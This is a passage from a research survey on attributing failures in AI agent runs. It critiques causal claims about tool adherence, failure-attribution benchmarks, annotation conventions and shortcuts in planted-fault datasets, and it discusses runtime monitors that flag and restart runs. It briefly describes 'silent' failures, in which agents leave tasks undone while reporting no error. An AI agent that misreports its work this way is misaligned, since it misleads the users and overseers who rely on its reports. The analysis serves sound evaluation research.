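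*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) separated the two using 9,374 recorded runs in which 19 agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python software. The agents combined 14 language models with 8 frameworks (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). Nearly every agent attempted every task, so runs could be compared with either the agent or the task held fixed.

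Within each agent's runs, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14.0 to 111.9 percent. But every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve, so its failed runs may have been longer because they were mostly on hard tasks. When runs on the same task were compared, the successful ones tended to be longer. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63 percent).

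Difficulty therefore accounts for much of the original link, but the reversed link is confounded by differences between agents, as Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge, because the runs compared on each task come from different agents. Suppose a careful agent always takes 50 steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a hasty one always takes 30 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If each attempts the same task 100 times, the successful runs will average 43 steps and the failed ones 35, although length is unrelated to success for either agent. To find out whether longer runs do better, we would need several runs of the same agent on the same task, and this data set has only one run for each pairing of agent and task.

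The same confounder affects Mehtiyev and Assunção's findings about strategy. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). But the agents they examined kept the same habits on simple and complex tasks. One built on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while one built on Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. Because the habit varies mainly between agents, 19 agents are too few to separate its effect from everything else that distinguishes a newer model from an older one. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs that start editing too soon, but making the older model read for nine steps first might not help it.

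Agents can also work quite differently and succeed about equally often. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, drew on 143,209 runs and found 60 pairs of agents that shared a framework and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, such as the number of actions and the share spent exploring, and found that 58 of the pairs differed on at least three. To see how often chance would produce this, they split repeated runs of one agent into two halves. The halves differed on three or more measures in under 1 percent of splits. The differences between agents are therefore real, but they evidently need not affect success, so a difference in behavior between a strong agent and a weak one is poor evidence of why the weak one fails.

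### Repeated runs of one agent on one task

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compares runs of the same agent on the same task. The data are public records from the Toolathlon benchmark, on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model–task pairs with exactly three runs, the model failed every time in 1,485, succeeded every time in 286, and had mixed results in the other 515 (22.5 percent). *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, also found mixed results in 28.0 percent of pairs within the first three attempts.

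Within a mixed pair, neither the model's ability nor the difficulty of the task can explain why one run succeeded and another failed. Lee calls this a natural experiment and proposes that failed runs drift away from the task's usual solution path. The "canonical" tools of a task are those that more than half of its successful runs used. If T is the set of tools used in a run and C the canonical set, the run's adherence is their overlap divided by their union:

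A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|.

In one task, the agent must create a GitHub milestone from a data source. The task's three canonical tools fetch JSON data, write a file and declare the task done. A run that used exactly these tools would have an adherence of 1. A run that used only the JSON tool and a tool for fetching web pages would have an adherence of 0.25, because one of the four distinct tools across the run and the canonical set appears in both. Adherence does not depend on the order of calls, repeated calls or the arguments passed to the tools.

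Across the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, the adherence of successful runs was higher by 0.060 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.077. A regression on the same runs associates a difference of this size with a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. Lee recomputed the gap in several ways:

| How the gap was computed | Gap in adherence |
|---|---|
| Canonical tools taken from all successful runs | 0.082 |
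| Leaving out the model's own runs | 0.067 |
| Leaving out all models from the same family (main result) | 0.060 |
| Counting only tools whose names don't refer to the task's subject | 0.036 |
| Adjusting for the length of the run | 0.053 |
| Dropping the most influential task | 0.050 |

The second and third rows matter most, because a successful run that helps to define the canonical set will resemble it. The gap stayed between 0.055 and 0.062 when the threshold for a canonical tool was changed from 50 percent to other values between 40 and 70 percent. The correlation is solid, but interpreting it as causal requires a further assumption.

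### What random sampling randomises

Lee assumes that the random seed, the number that determines the model's draws, is independent of whether a run would succeed. The sampler has no information about which draws lead to success, so differences in behavior within a pair should act like random assignment.

The premise is reasonable, but the supposed cause is adherence, not the seed. When an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the refund agent reads the policy, the coin affects nothing else. In a recorded run, the same series of random draws determines the tools, the arguments, the reasoning and the final answer. The gap measures the effect of adherence only if adherence is independent of everything else in the run that affects success, and a random seed doesn't ensure this.

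Suppose an unlucky draw makes the refund agent mistype the order number at step 3. The lookup fails, the agent tries several unusual tools to find the order, and it eventually refunds the wrong one. The mistyped number caused both the low adherence and the failure. Forcing the agent back to its usual tools would not correct the number. The measure ignores arguments, so adherence would not drop until the agent began trying unusual tools.

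Lee supports the assumption with a test based on the first tool call. In pairs whose runs began with different tools, those that began with the less common choice succeeded 51.3 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. All three runs start from the same history, so the choice of first tool is random, and the result shows that this choice seldom matters. From the second call on, however, the histories differ, and the agent's choice of tool can depend on what has already gone wrong. Lee accepts that some unobserved property of a run could raise both its adherence and its chance of success.

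### A gap that opens at the end

The timing of the gap might help to decide whether low adherence causes failure or is a symptom of it. Lee measured adherence at five points of each run:

| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | −0.002 |
| 25 percent | 0.011 |
| 50 percent | 0.012 |
| 75 percent | 0.015 |
| 100 percent | 0.039 |

The first three values are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the fourth barely is. Lee concludes that no single early mistake decides the outcome and that the agent drifts gradually. But the gap hardly changes between 25 and 75 percent of the run, then more than doubles in the last quarter. A late gap could result from gradual drift or from an early mistake in a tool call's argument that only later leads the agent to use unusual tools.

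A simpler explanation is that a failed run can have low adherence because it stops before the final steps of the task. Two of the three canonical tools in the milestone task, writing the file and declaring the task done, belong to those steps. Lee describes a failed run in which the model GLM-4.6 made the same first five calls as in its successful run, then fetched a web page, made 32 more calls outside the canonical set, and stopped without writing the file. Its adherence is low partly for this reason, and to that extent adherence measures the outcome itself. Restricting the comparison to tools with general names does not solve this, since a tool for declaring a task done has a general name.

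Very short runs raise a similar problem. The analysis by stage of the run excludes runs with fewer than four tool calls, along with some others, and its final gap is 0.039 instead of 0.060. Some of the difference presumably comes from runs that ended almost immediately and so used few tools of any kind. Recomputing the gap without the tools that finish a task would show how much of the gap remains.

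Other work suggests that mistakes can happen well before they become visible. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and marked the decisive error, meaning the one that in hindsight determined the failure. Half of the runs had reached this error by step 7, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. Runs in the full data set averaged about 35 steps. These are different tasks, and the labels are judgments, whose reliability the next section examines. Still, such a delay would make tool use diverge late even without drift.

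### State dependence and heterogeneity

Lee's second main result is about off-path calls, which use a tool outside the canonical set. In 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, an off-path call raised the probability that the next call was also off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1 percent. Lee takes this to mean that drift reinforces itself, because each deviation changes the history and makes another more likely.

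An off-path call can be more likely after another off-path call even if no call affects the next. Suppose that each call has a 10 percent chance of being off-path in half of all runs and a 50 percent chance in the other half, whatever came before. Overall, 30 percent of calls are off-path, and both calls in a consecutive pair are off-path (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 13 percent of the time. The chance of an off-path call is therefore 13/30 = 43 percent after an off-path call, but (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 ÷ 0.7 = 24 percent after an on-path call. This 19-point difference arises because an off-path call probably comes from a run of the second kind.

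The economist James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) examines the same problem in employment. Heckman observes that women who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Working may itself make later work more likely, for example by raising a woman's wage. This is called true state dependence. Or women may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, and past work merely indicates which women are likely to work. This is called heterogeneity, and the dependence it produces is spurious.

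Heckman illustrates the two explanations with people who draw red and black balls from urns. Under heterogeneity, the urns have different contents, which never change. Under state dependence, the urns start out the same, but drawing a red ball adds more red ones. In a special case, the two are indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Suppose each urn starts with one ball of each color, and each person returns every ball they draw along with another of the same color. The probability of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the urns never change but every proportion of red is equally likely, the probability is also 1/3, and the two schemes give the same probabilities for longer sequences as well.

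In other cases, an analyst can improve the comparison by giving each person a separate intercept in the regression, which removes any constant difference between people. Lee gives each run its own intercept, so each run is compared only with itself, and the mixture of 10 percent and 50 percent runs cannot explain the 22.7 points.

In a fourth urn scheme, the contents of each urn change over time for reasons unrelated to the balls drawn. A separate intercept for each run removes the run's average tendency to go off-path but not changes in that tendency. Suppose that in every run each call has a 10 percent chance of being off-path in the first half and a 50 percent chance in the second. Apart from the pair of calls that straddles the middle, the 43 and 24 percent from before now appear within every run. The runs do not differ, so the intercepts have nothing to remove, and there is still no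 reinforcement. Heckman notes that the simple regression test assumes that this scheme does not occur.

Agent runs probably change in this way. A task has phases, and an agent that decides to read ten web pages with a tool outside the canonical set will make ten off-path calls from one decision. The agent with the mistyped order number will keep searching as long as the number is wrong. Retries add to the effect, because an off-path call that fails and is tried again counts as two deviations. Lee finds that agents repeat a failed tool in about 47 percent of error events, whether or not the run later succeeds. The association is nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so whatever produces it is mostly compatible with success.

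In short sequences, however, separate intercepts make the estimated dependence too small. Heckman notes that with only two observations per person, the estimate can never be positive. The runs here supply about 23 pairs each, so the bias is probably a few points, and the estimate of 22.7 may be slightly too low. The off-path calls clearly cluster, but testing whether one deviation causes the next would require imposing an off-path call on a random half of otherwise identical runs and counting the deviations that follow.

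### A gain from restarts that nobody measured

Lee proposes a monitor that checks adherence when a run is 75 percent complete and restarts the lowest third. The abstract states that this raises the success rate of the restarted runs by 8.8 percentage points, from 44.9 to 53.7 percent, but Lee estimated this gain from the regression without restarting any runs. Lee used the regression to predict each flagged run's chance of success at its actual adherence and at the adherence of successful runs by the same model on the same task. The gain is the average difference between the two predictions. It is a causal effect only if adherence causes success and a restart would raise adherence to the level of those successful runs. The confidence interval, from 7.6 to 9.9 points, doesn't account for uncertainty about either condition.

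The published counts give a rough estimate of how often a fresh attempt would succeed. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p in each independent run, a mixed result contains two successes with probability p and one success with probability 1 − p. The share of mixed pairs with two successes, 248 of 515 or 48 percent, therefore estimates their average p. If the flagged runs are spread evenly over these pairs, replacing them with fresh attempts would raise their success rate from 44.9 to about 48 percent. A monitor would also have to recognise the 75 percent mark during the run, before the run's length is known.

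Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, argue more generally that recorded runs can suggest where to intervene but cannot alone identify the effect of intervening. To identify that effect, each time the agent proposes a tool call of a chosen kind, their software randomly sends the call either to a reviewer or straight to the tool. On a customer-service benchmark, they estimate that review raises the success rate for several kinds of call that handle orders. Lee likewise recommends an experiment that branches runs at the 75 percent point. A later section describes studies that restarted real runs.

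### Causal graphs from logs

Other researchers try to recover the whole network of influences in a run instead of testing one suspected cause. One family of methods, called causal discovery, infers the network from statistical independence. Suppose skipping the policy affects the refund agent's success only through the amount. Then among runs with the same amount, those that skip the policy succeed as often as those that don't, so the algorithm draws no direct arrow from skipping to success. It repeats such tests for all the variables and uses the order of events, among other things, to decide which way the remaining arrows point.

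The inference requires strong assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes. Faithfulness is the assumption that effects do not cancel exactly. It would fail if reading the policy helped by supplying the right rate but did equal harm by lengthening the history, and the algorithm would then find no overall link between reading and success. Standard methods also assume that no unmeasured cause influences two of the variables, and that the relations between variables stay the same throughout the data.

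In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recognise that the last two assumptions fail for groups of cooperating agents, because external services slow down or change and agents alter how they work together during a run. Their algorithm therefore uses a neural network to condense features of the task, the configuration and the run into a "context vector", then tests for independence given that vector. They prove that with enough data the algorithm recovers the true graph, assuming the Markov condition, faithfulness and what they call contextual sufficiency.

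The analysis depends most on that last assumption, because the context vector has to stand in for the hidden causes and can contain only what left some trace in the data. If a search service returned outdated results and the log doesn't show this, conditioning on the vector cannot correct for it. If the vector includes features of later steps, conditioning on it can also distort the estimated effects of earlier steps, just as selecting runs by the refund amount distorted the comparison between agents that read the policy and agents that skipped it.

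The data also make statistical comparison difficult. Ma and colleagues used Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators named the agent and step responsible for each failure. Step 5 in one system may have nothing in common with step 5 in another, so there are few repeated observations from which to learn a stable relation. Because every run failed, the data alone cannot show which steps make success more likely.

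One rule in the method also conflicts with the example given for it. Ma and colleagues reverse the arrows that show data flow between agents and call the result a causal graph. In their example, though, a data-collecting agent passes faulty data to an analyst, whose analysis then fails, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. Following the data backwards is a sensible way to search for the source of an error, but the reversed arrows point from effect to cause.

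Their main test is agreement with the annotators, which the next section covers. They also tried repairs on 50 failed runs. A language model rewrote the step that the method had identified as the cause, and the system ran again from there. The success rate was 37.8 percent, compared with 15.4 percent without a repair and 18.3 percent after a random modification. This is better evidence than agreement with labels because it comes from changing the runs. But the random modifications differed from the targeted repairs in content as well as location. A targeted instruction may help wherever it is inserted, so the comparison can't separate the value of finding the right step from that of writing a useful correction.

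In a second family of methods, a language model reads the log and then draws the graph. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called CHIEF. A model divides the run into subtasks and links steps that pass information to one another. It then writes down what each subtask should have achieved and works backwards through those that fell short. To separate causes from symptoms, it checks whether a faulty step had received correct inputs, and it rules out as a cause any step whose error the agents later repaired.

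CHIEF treats each log separately, so it makes no statistical assumption about stable dynamics. It does assume that the log contains everything relevant and that the model can reason correctly about how the task works. Wang, Wu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, but the method never corrects a step and reruns the task. Instead, the model predicts what a correction would have changed, and the researchers tested these predictions only against the labels in Who&When. They acknowledge that an invented link in the graph can affect the diagnosis, and that the method looks for a single decisive error when several small ones may have accumulated.

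*SIRCA* (2026) starts from a user's complaint, traces its possible origins through a graph of the run, and has a language model assess proposed repairs without carrying them out. The paper calls these "static interventions", but they are not interventions in Pearl's sense because no variable is set.

*Error Trace Regression* scores how unusual each step is compared with a collection of healthy runs, then uses that score and the step's position to estimate the probability that the run is heading for failure. The paper proves that its estimator is consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, but this does not make the estimated quantity causal. On three benchmarks, the method had a sensitivity (the share of true root-cause steps it found) of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the model's own probabilities. A method can have high sensitivity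 and still wrongly flag many other steps.

How unusual a step is can also be a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A hard ticket produces unusual steps even when the agent handles it well. If an agent relies on the outdated policy in most of its runs, many of those runs will still be successful, because the old and new rates give the same refund on some orders. Its mistake at step 5 will look normal compared with those successful runs.

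## Human labels, model judges and planted faults

Researchers usually test methods such as CHIEF against human labels. A person reads the log of a failed run and marks the decisive step, the method picks a step from the same log, and the score is the share of runs in which the two steps match. Whether a high score also means that the method has found the causes of failure depends on how the annotator chose the labels.

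### Agreement with an annotator

Who&When introduced this kind of test in 2025. Of its 184 failed runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 126 come from teams that software assembled.

The benchmark's creators tested three ways of prompting a language model to act as the judge. The first gives the judge the whole log at once. The second shows it one step at a time and asks after each whether the decisive error has occurred. The third is a binary search, in which the judge repeatedly picks the half of the log it thinks contains the error until one step is left. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs. Accuracy was much lower for steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the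 best step accuracy from those tests was 25.4 percent for the automatically assembled teams and 8.6 percent for Magentic-One, whose runs are about six times as long.

Scores have risen since. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a language model's internal activations while the model reads the log. Their method identifies the labelled step in 45.4 percent of the automatically assembled runs and 33.3 percent of the Magentic-One runs.

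Longer runs remain difficult to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, with a median of 145 steps, on tasks such as repairing software and planning trips. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, five existing methods identified the exact step at fault in 2.8 to 13.2 percent of these runs, compared with 30.4 to 36.4 percent on Who&When. The paper's own method, which searches the log for suspicious passages and then checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error, reached 24.1 percent on LongRCA Bench. The two benchmarks cover different tasks, so length may not account for the whole drop.

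People also disagree about long runs. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of independent annotations. The annotators chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent. Two experts settled the disagreements before the benchmark was released, so the final labels are probably more consistent than the original annotations. Still, a judge that misses the label in three-quarters of runs is failing at a task on which trained annotators often disagree.

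### The experiment that a label assumes

Jin and colleagues write out the definition of a decisive error that Who&When uses. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t, replace the action a_t with a feasible corrected action, and let the system continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest one:

t* = min{t : step t is a decisive error}.

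This definition describes an experiment that the annotators didn't carry out. They read the log and predicted what would have happened. A judge that agrees with their label has made the same prediction.

The experiment would also need a more careful definition than this one. A single rerun can succeed or fail by chance, and many actions that were not errors would meet the definition. In the refund run, the agent's action at step 1 was harmless, but the run would probably have succeeded if the agent had opened the current policy then instead. Taken literally, the definition makes step 1 the root cause. Annotators avoid this by first deciding which steps were mistakes, but the definition includes no rule for deciding.

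*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured an agent's chance of success before and after a labelled step and found that it often did not fall. The next section describes the experiments.

Annotators may also lack the information they need. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received, so an annotator may be unable to tell whether an agent that searched for the wrong name misread its instructions or followed them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 184 failures in Who&When and concluded that in at least 21 percent, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such logs.

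The TraceElephant benchmark uses 220 failed runs with complete records to measure how much complete records matter. One judge, an agent that can look things up in the record, named the labelled step in 30 percent of runs. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the same judge named it in 17 percent.

### Where the error began or where it became fatal

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent invents a fact at step t, and the verifier that is supposed to catch such inventions at step t + 2 misses it. They blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then.

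The two definitions can give very different answers for the same run:

| Definition of the decisive step | Refund run | Invented fact that the verifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction would bring success | Step 5, where the agent skips the current policy | The agent's invention |
| Earliest step after which failure is inevitable | Step 40, where it pays the wrong amount | The verifier's oversight |

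A judge that applied the first definition perfectly would be marked wrong on both runs if the annotator had used the second. The first definition suits a developer who wants to prevent the error, and the second suits one who is deciding where to put a last check, so neither is correct in general.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how much a mismatch of this kind can reduce agreement between a judge and the labels. One of their datasets contained failed runs by an airline's customer-service agent. In most of these runs the agent gave up, and by convention the label marked the point where it did. A judge built on Mistral-24B agreed with the label in 41 percent of runs, and in 85 percent after they explained the convention in the prompt. Without the explanation, the judge had presumably interpreted most of the runs correctly but looked for an early cause.

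There is similar evidence for Who&When. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace 88 failures from the dataset back to the first fault whose consequences reached the final answer. In 37, that fault came before the step the human annotators had marked. The model's annotations are also judgments, so this shows that asking a different question can change which step is marked, but it doesn't show which answers are right.

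### Failures with several possible causes

Even under a single definition, a run may have no single decisive step. The paper on DoVer, a method that tests suspected causes by repairing them, reports that its annotators labeled 29 Who&When cases again and were uncertain about 14. Annotators of another benchmark, TRAIL, could mark as many errors as they found, and 81 percent of its 143 runs have more than one, with an average of four. An annotator who must choose only one error has to decide which mattered most, and the log may not show which did.

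Responsibility can be unclear even when the error is obvious. Suppose an orchestrator gives a vague instruction and a web-browsing agent interprets it badly. Either a better instruction or a more sensible reading would have rescued the run. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues mark the instruction if it already contained the error, and the agent's step only if the agent introduced a new one. This rule makes annotators more consistent, but it picks one step by convention, when testing each fix separately might show that both steps were responsible.

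*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* allows several valid attributions for each failure. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks underestimated how well language models do the task, because a judge could name a real cause and still be marked wrong. This is a fair criticism of scoring against one label, but accepting more answers also makes lucky guesses more common. If a run has ten steps and four count as correct, a random guess succeeds 40 percent of the time, so only the margin above 40 percent is informative.

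Each label in Who&When has to name an agent and a step, so it can't record a failure caused by something outside the agents. Wang and colleagues scanned the text of the benchmark's raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45 percent) ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator. The software around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the label identifies an agent other than the orchestrator as the one at fault.

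Those labels may still be right. The agents may already have been pursuing a hopeless plan when the filter stopped them, or an earlier mistake may have led them to the text that triggered it. But each label implies that correcting one step would have made the run succeed, and the corrected run would also have had to get past the filter. A developer who relied on the labels would try to improve the web-browsing agent and might never learn about the crashes.

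### Scores that require no reading

A judge can also match the labels without understanding the runs, if labels tend to fall in predictable places. Naagarajan and Streif show this with SILENT-Bench, a set of runs in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. Its failures are silent, meaning the agent leaves the task undone but reports no error and ends with a polite message.

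For these tasks, success depends only on the final state of a database, so replay can establish when a run became unrecoverable. Replay first applies the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to obtain the target state. It then checks at each point in the failed run whether the correct actions could still produce that state. If the answer changes from yes to no, the step where it changes is decisive, as with a refund that the agent cannot reverse.

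Of 596 failures by the model Llama-3.1-8B, only 66 (11 percent) had a decisive step in this sense. In the other 530, the goal was still within reach when the agent stopped, often by passing the customer to a human. SILENT-Bench labels these failures at the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or close to the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time on the three sets of runs by Llama models. It was right only 15 and 41 percent of the time on runs by two other models, because those models more often made a harmful change to the database.

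The result is partly circular, as they acknowledge, because their own convention puts the labels at the end. It shows how a convention can produce high scores. A check on 38 failures with a verified decisive step supports this, since the best position rule was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a random guess.

The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step also varies widely between settings. With the same agent, it was 2 percent for the shop and 36 percent for the airline. For GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks, it was 87 percent. For a coding agent, it was 8 percent when the correct repair, applied on top of the agent's changes, had to pass the tests, and 52 percent when it was enough that the repair could still be applied.

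A failure without a point of no return can still have a cause. Suppose the refund agent reads the outdated policy, wrongly concludes that the customer is owed nothing, and hands the case to a human at step 40. Nothing in the database has changed, and the correct actions would still work. Yet if the agent had opened the current policy at step 5, it would probably have issued the right refund. The replay test shows only whether success was still possible, but finding the cause requires knowing how likely this agent was to succeed.

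### Correcting for position

To separate skill from position, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content of the run:

L = Acc(method) − A_pos.

Here Acc(method) is the method's accuracy, and A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three position rules, which respectively always name the first, middle and last step. When auditing a benchmark, they choose the rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that a chance fit doesn't inflate A_pos. They count a method as better than the position rule only if the uncertainty around L excludes zero.

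They applied this test to ten published results on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right 15.9 percent of the time on the automatically assembled teams, and always naming the last step is right 12.1 percent of the time on Magentic-One.

| Method | Runs | Step accuracy (percent) | L (points) | Clearly above position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Assembled teams | 51.6 | 35.7 | Yes |
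| AgenTracer, given the task's answer | Assembled teams | 42.9 | 27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Assembled teams | 38.1 | 22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | Assembled teams | 37.3 | 21.4 | Yes |
| Best original method | Assembled teams | 25.4 | 9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3 | 17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6 | 15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Magentic-One | 20.7 | 8.6 | No |
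| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17.2 | 5.1 | No |
| Best original method | Magentic-One | 8.6 | −3.4 | No |

Six of the ten results survive, so these methods do extract some information from the logs. CHIEF's margin is uncertain because it comes from only 58 runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval extends from 2 to 31 points. The comparison also depends on which rules it includes. Of the rules that always name the same step number, the best on the assembled teams names the second step and is right 26.0 percent of the time. That is slightly better than the best result in the original tests, in which a language model read each log.

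A positive L shows that a method uses the content of a run, but it may still be using the wrong content. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Xu and Gao therefore extended the search for shortcuts by testing how well simple predictors could predict the labels from only part of each run, such as the agents' names or the text of one step at a time. A predictor that sees each step in isolation cannot check a claim against earlier evidence, so if it succeeds, the benchmark doesn't require that check.

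The audit also found a shortcut in the scoring of Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of all faulty agents. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, blaming every agent in every conversation scored 49.2 percent, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0 percent. When only the exact set counted as correct, blaming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

### Labels made by experiment

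Many of these difficulties arise because annotators have to guess what a correction would have done. *AgenTracer* (2026) instead produces labels by changing runs, in two ways. It replaces an action in a failed run with a corrected one and replays the run from that point. If the run now succeeds, the corrected step becomes a candidate for the label. It also plants a fault in a successful run. If the run now fails, the label is the step with the fault. The paper uses the resulting data to train a small language model as a judge.

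The first method carries out the experiment that the usual definition assumes, but chance successes can easily make its results misleading. In the simulated back office described earlier, agents restored to a random step of a failed run succeeded in 27.7 percent of continuations without any correction. Suppose someone tests the steps in order, reruns the agent once from each step with a useless correction, and stops at the first success. If each rerun has a 27.7 percent chance of success, the search will stop after 1/0.277 ≈ 3.6 steps on average, and the tester will blame a step near the start of the run without evidence. To avoid this, the tester has to rerun the agent from each step several times, both with and without the correction.

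The second method, planting a fault, appears to remove the need for judgment, because the experimenter knows what went wrong and where. It also makes very large benchmarks practical. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures made this way. Its software replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. The same steps led to success before, so if the run now fails, there is good reason to suspect the injected error.

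Here too, the original success was only one sample of the possible continuations. Suppose an agent would succeed in 80 percent of continuations from the replayed point, but in only 30 percent once it has made the planted error. Out of 100 runs with the error, 70 fail. If the error never helps, 20 of these would have failed without it, so it made the difference in 50 of the 70, or 71 percent. In the other 20, the label identifies an error that occurred but did not change the outcome. The agent may have noticed and repaired the planted error before failing for another reason. The more reliably the agent succeeds without the error, the fewer such labels there are.

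### Traces of the injection

Planting a fault can leave marks in the log that are unrelated to the fault. Xu and Gao found this in one part of Who&When Pro, which contains 311 runs of an agent that moves household objects around in a text game. Each run has 30 steps, and the agent normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. To inject an error, the benchmark's software adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then lets the run resume. The resumed steps contain no reasoning. A rule that checks only whether steps contain reasoning, and picks the last one that does, therefore finds the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs.

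The wording of the reasoning also reveals where the error is. A simple classifier based on which words appear in the reasoning, applied to one step at a time, found the error in all 311 runs. It also found 95.2 percent of errors in a much larger part of the benchmark, built on a different agent, where the reasoning usually continues to the end of the run. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 found 58.8 and 57.2 percent of errors in the text game after reading the complete runs.

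Some of the classifier's success may be legitimate. In one run, the task is to put a cellphone in a desk, and the agent argues that a CD is similar enough to use instead. A careful reader could spot this mistake from that step alone. But in another run, the agent says it has accounted for a book, and only the earlier steps show that it never found one. The classifier identifies that step too, although it cannot see the earlier ones. Xu and Gao point out that they can't tell from their tests how much the classifier relies on the mistakes themselves and how much on traces of the injection.

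To test whether judges relied on the first giveaway, the point where the reasoning stopped, the researchers had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error. This extended the reasoning to step 30 but left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so neither had depended much on where the reasoning stopped.

The results were very different for two smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels. Before the change, these judges found at least 99.7 percent of the errors, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the larger one lost 31 or 36 points, depending on the training run, and the smaller one lost 98 or 99. No one could have predicted these drops from their original scores, which would have ranked them far above judges that read the runs more carefully on a leaderboard.

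### From planted faults to natural ones

A judge that finds planted faults may miss natural ones even if the injection leaves no technical traces. Experimenters usually plant one fault in an otherwise good run, while a natural failure may involve several small mistakes. A planted fault also interrupts what the agent was doing, whereas an agent's own mistake tends to follow from its earlier reasoning and look plausible in context.

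AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure, allows a direct comparison. Judges see a growing part of each run and have to raise the alarm at the first faulty turn. Xu and Gao separated the scores on its 108 planted failures from those on its 55 natural ones:

| Judge | All (percent) | Natural (percent) | Planted (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees only the current turn | 50.3 | 20.0 | 65.7 |
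| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal activations | 62.0 | 30.9 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 54.5 | 63.9 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same overall score, but the word classifier is much better at finding planted failures and much worse at finding natural ones. The classifier trained on activations has the highest overall score only because 66 percent of the failures are planted. If that share fell below 63 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake it.

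The gap in this comparison may partly reflect the type of task, because every failure in a coding task is planted, while most failures in tool-using tasks are natural. Among the 68 failures in tool-using tasks, the word classifier's advantage on planted faults shrinks from 45.7 to 12.5 points, which could be due to chance.

A larger sample of 468 failures, all from such tasks, gives clearer evidence that planted faults have a recognisable style. On the planted failures, a classifier that used the words of each turn found 64.2 percent of the errors, while one that used only the turn's position, length and format found 44.6 percent. On the natural failures, the first classifier found 58.1 percent and the second found 63.1 percent, so using the words gave no advantage.

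The same contrast appears between benchmarks. Jin and colleagues tested their own method and prompted judges on both Who&When and the text runs of Who&When Pro:

| Method | Who&When Pro, planted (percent) | Who&When, assembled teams (percent) | Who&When, Magentic-One (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.7 | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, shown one step at a time | 63.6 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| ReCast | 91.4 | 45.4 | 33.3 |

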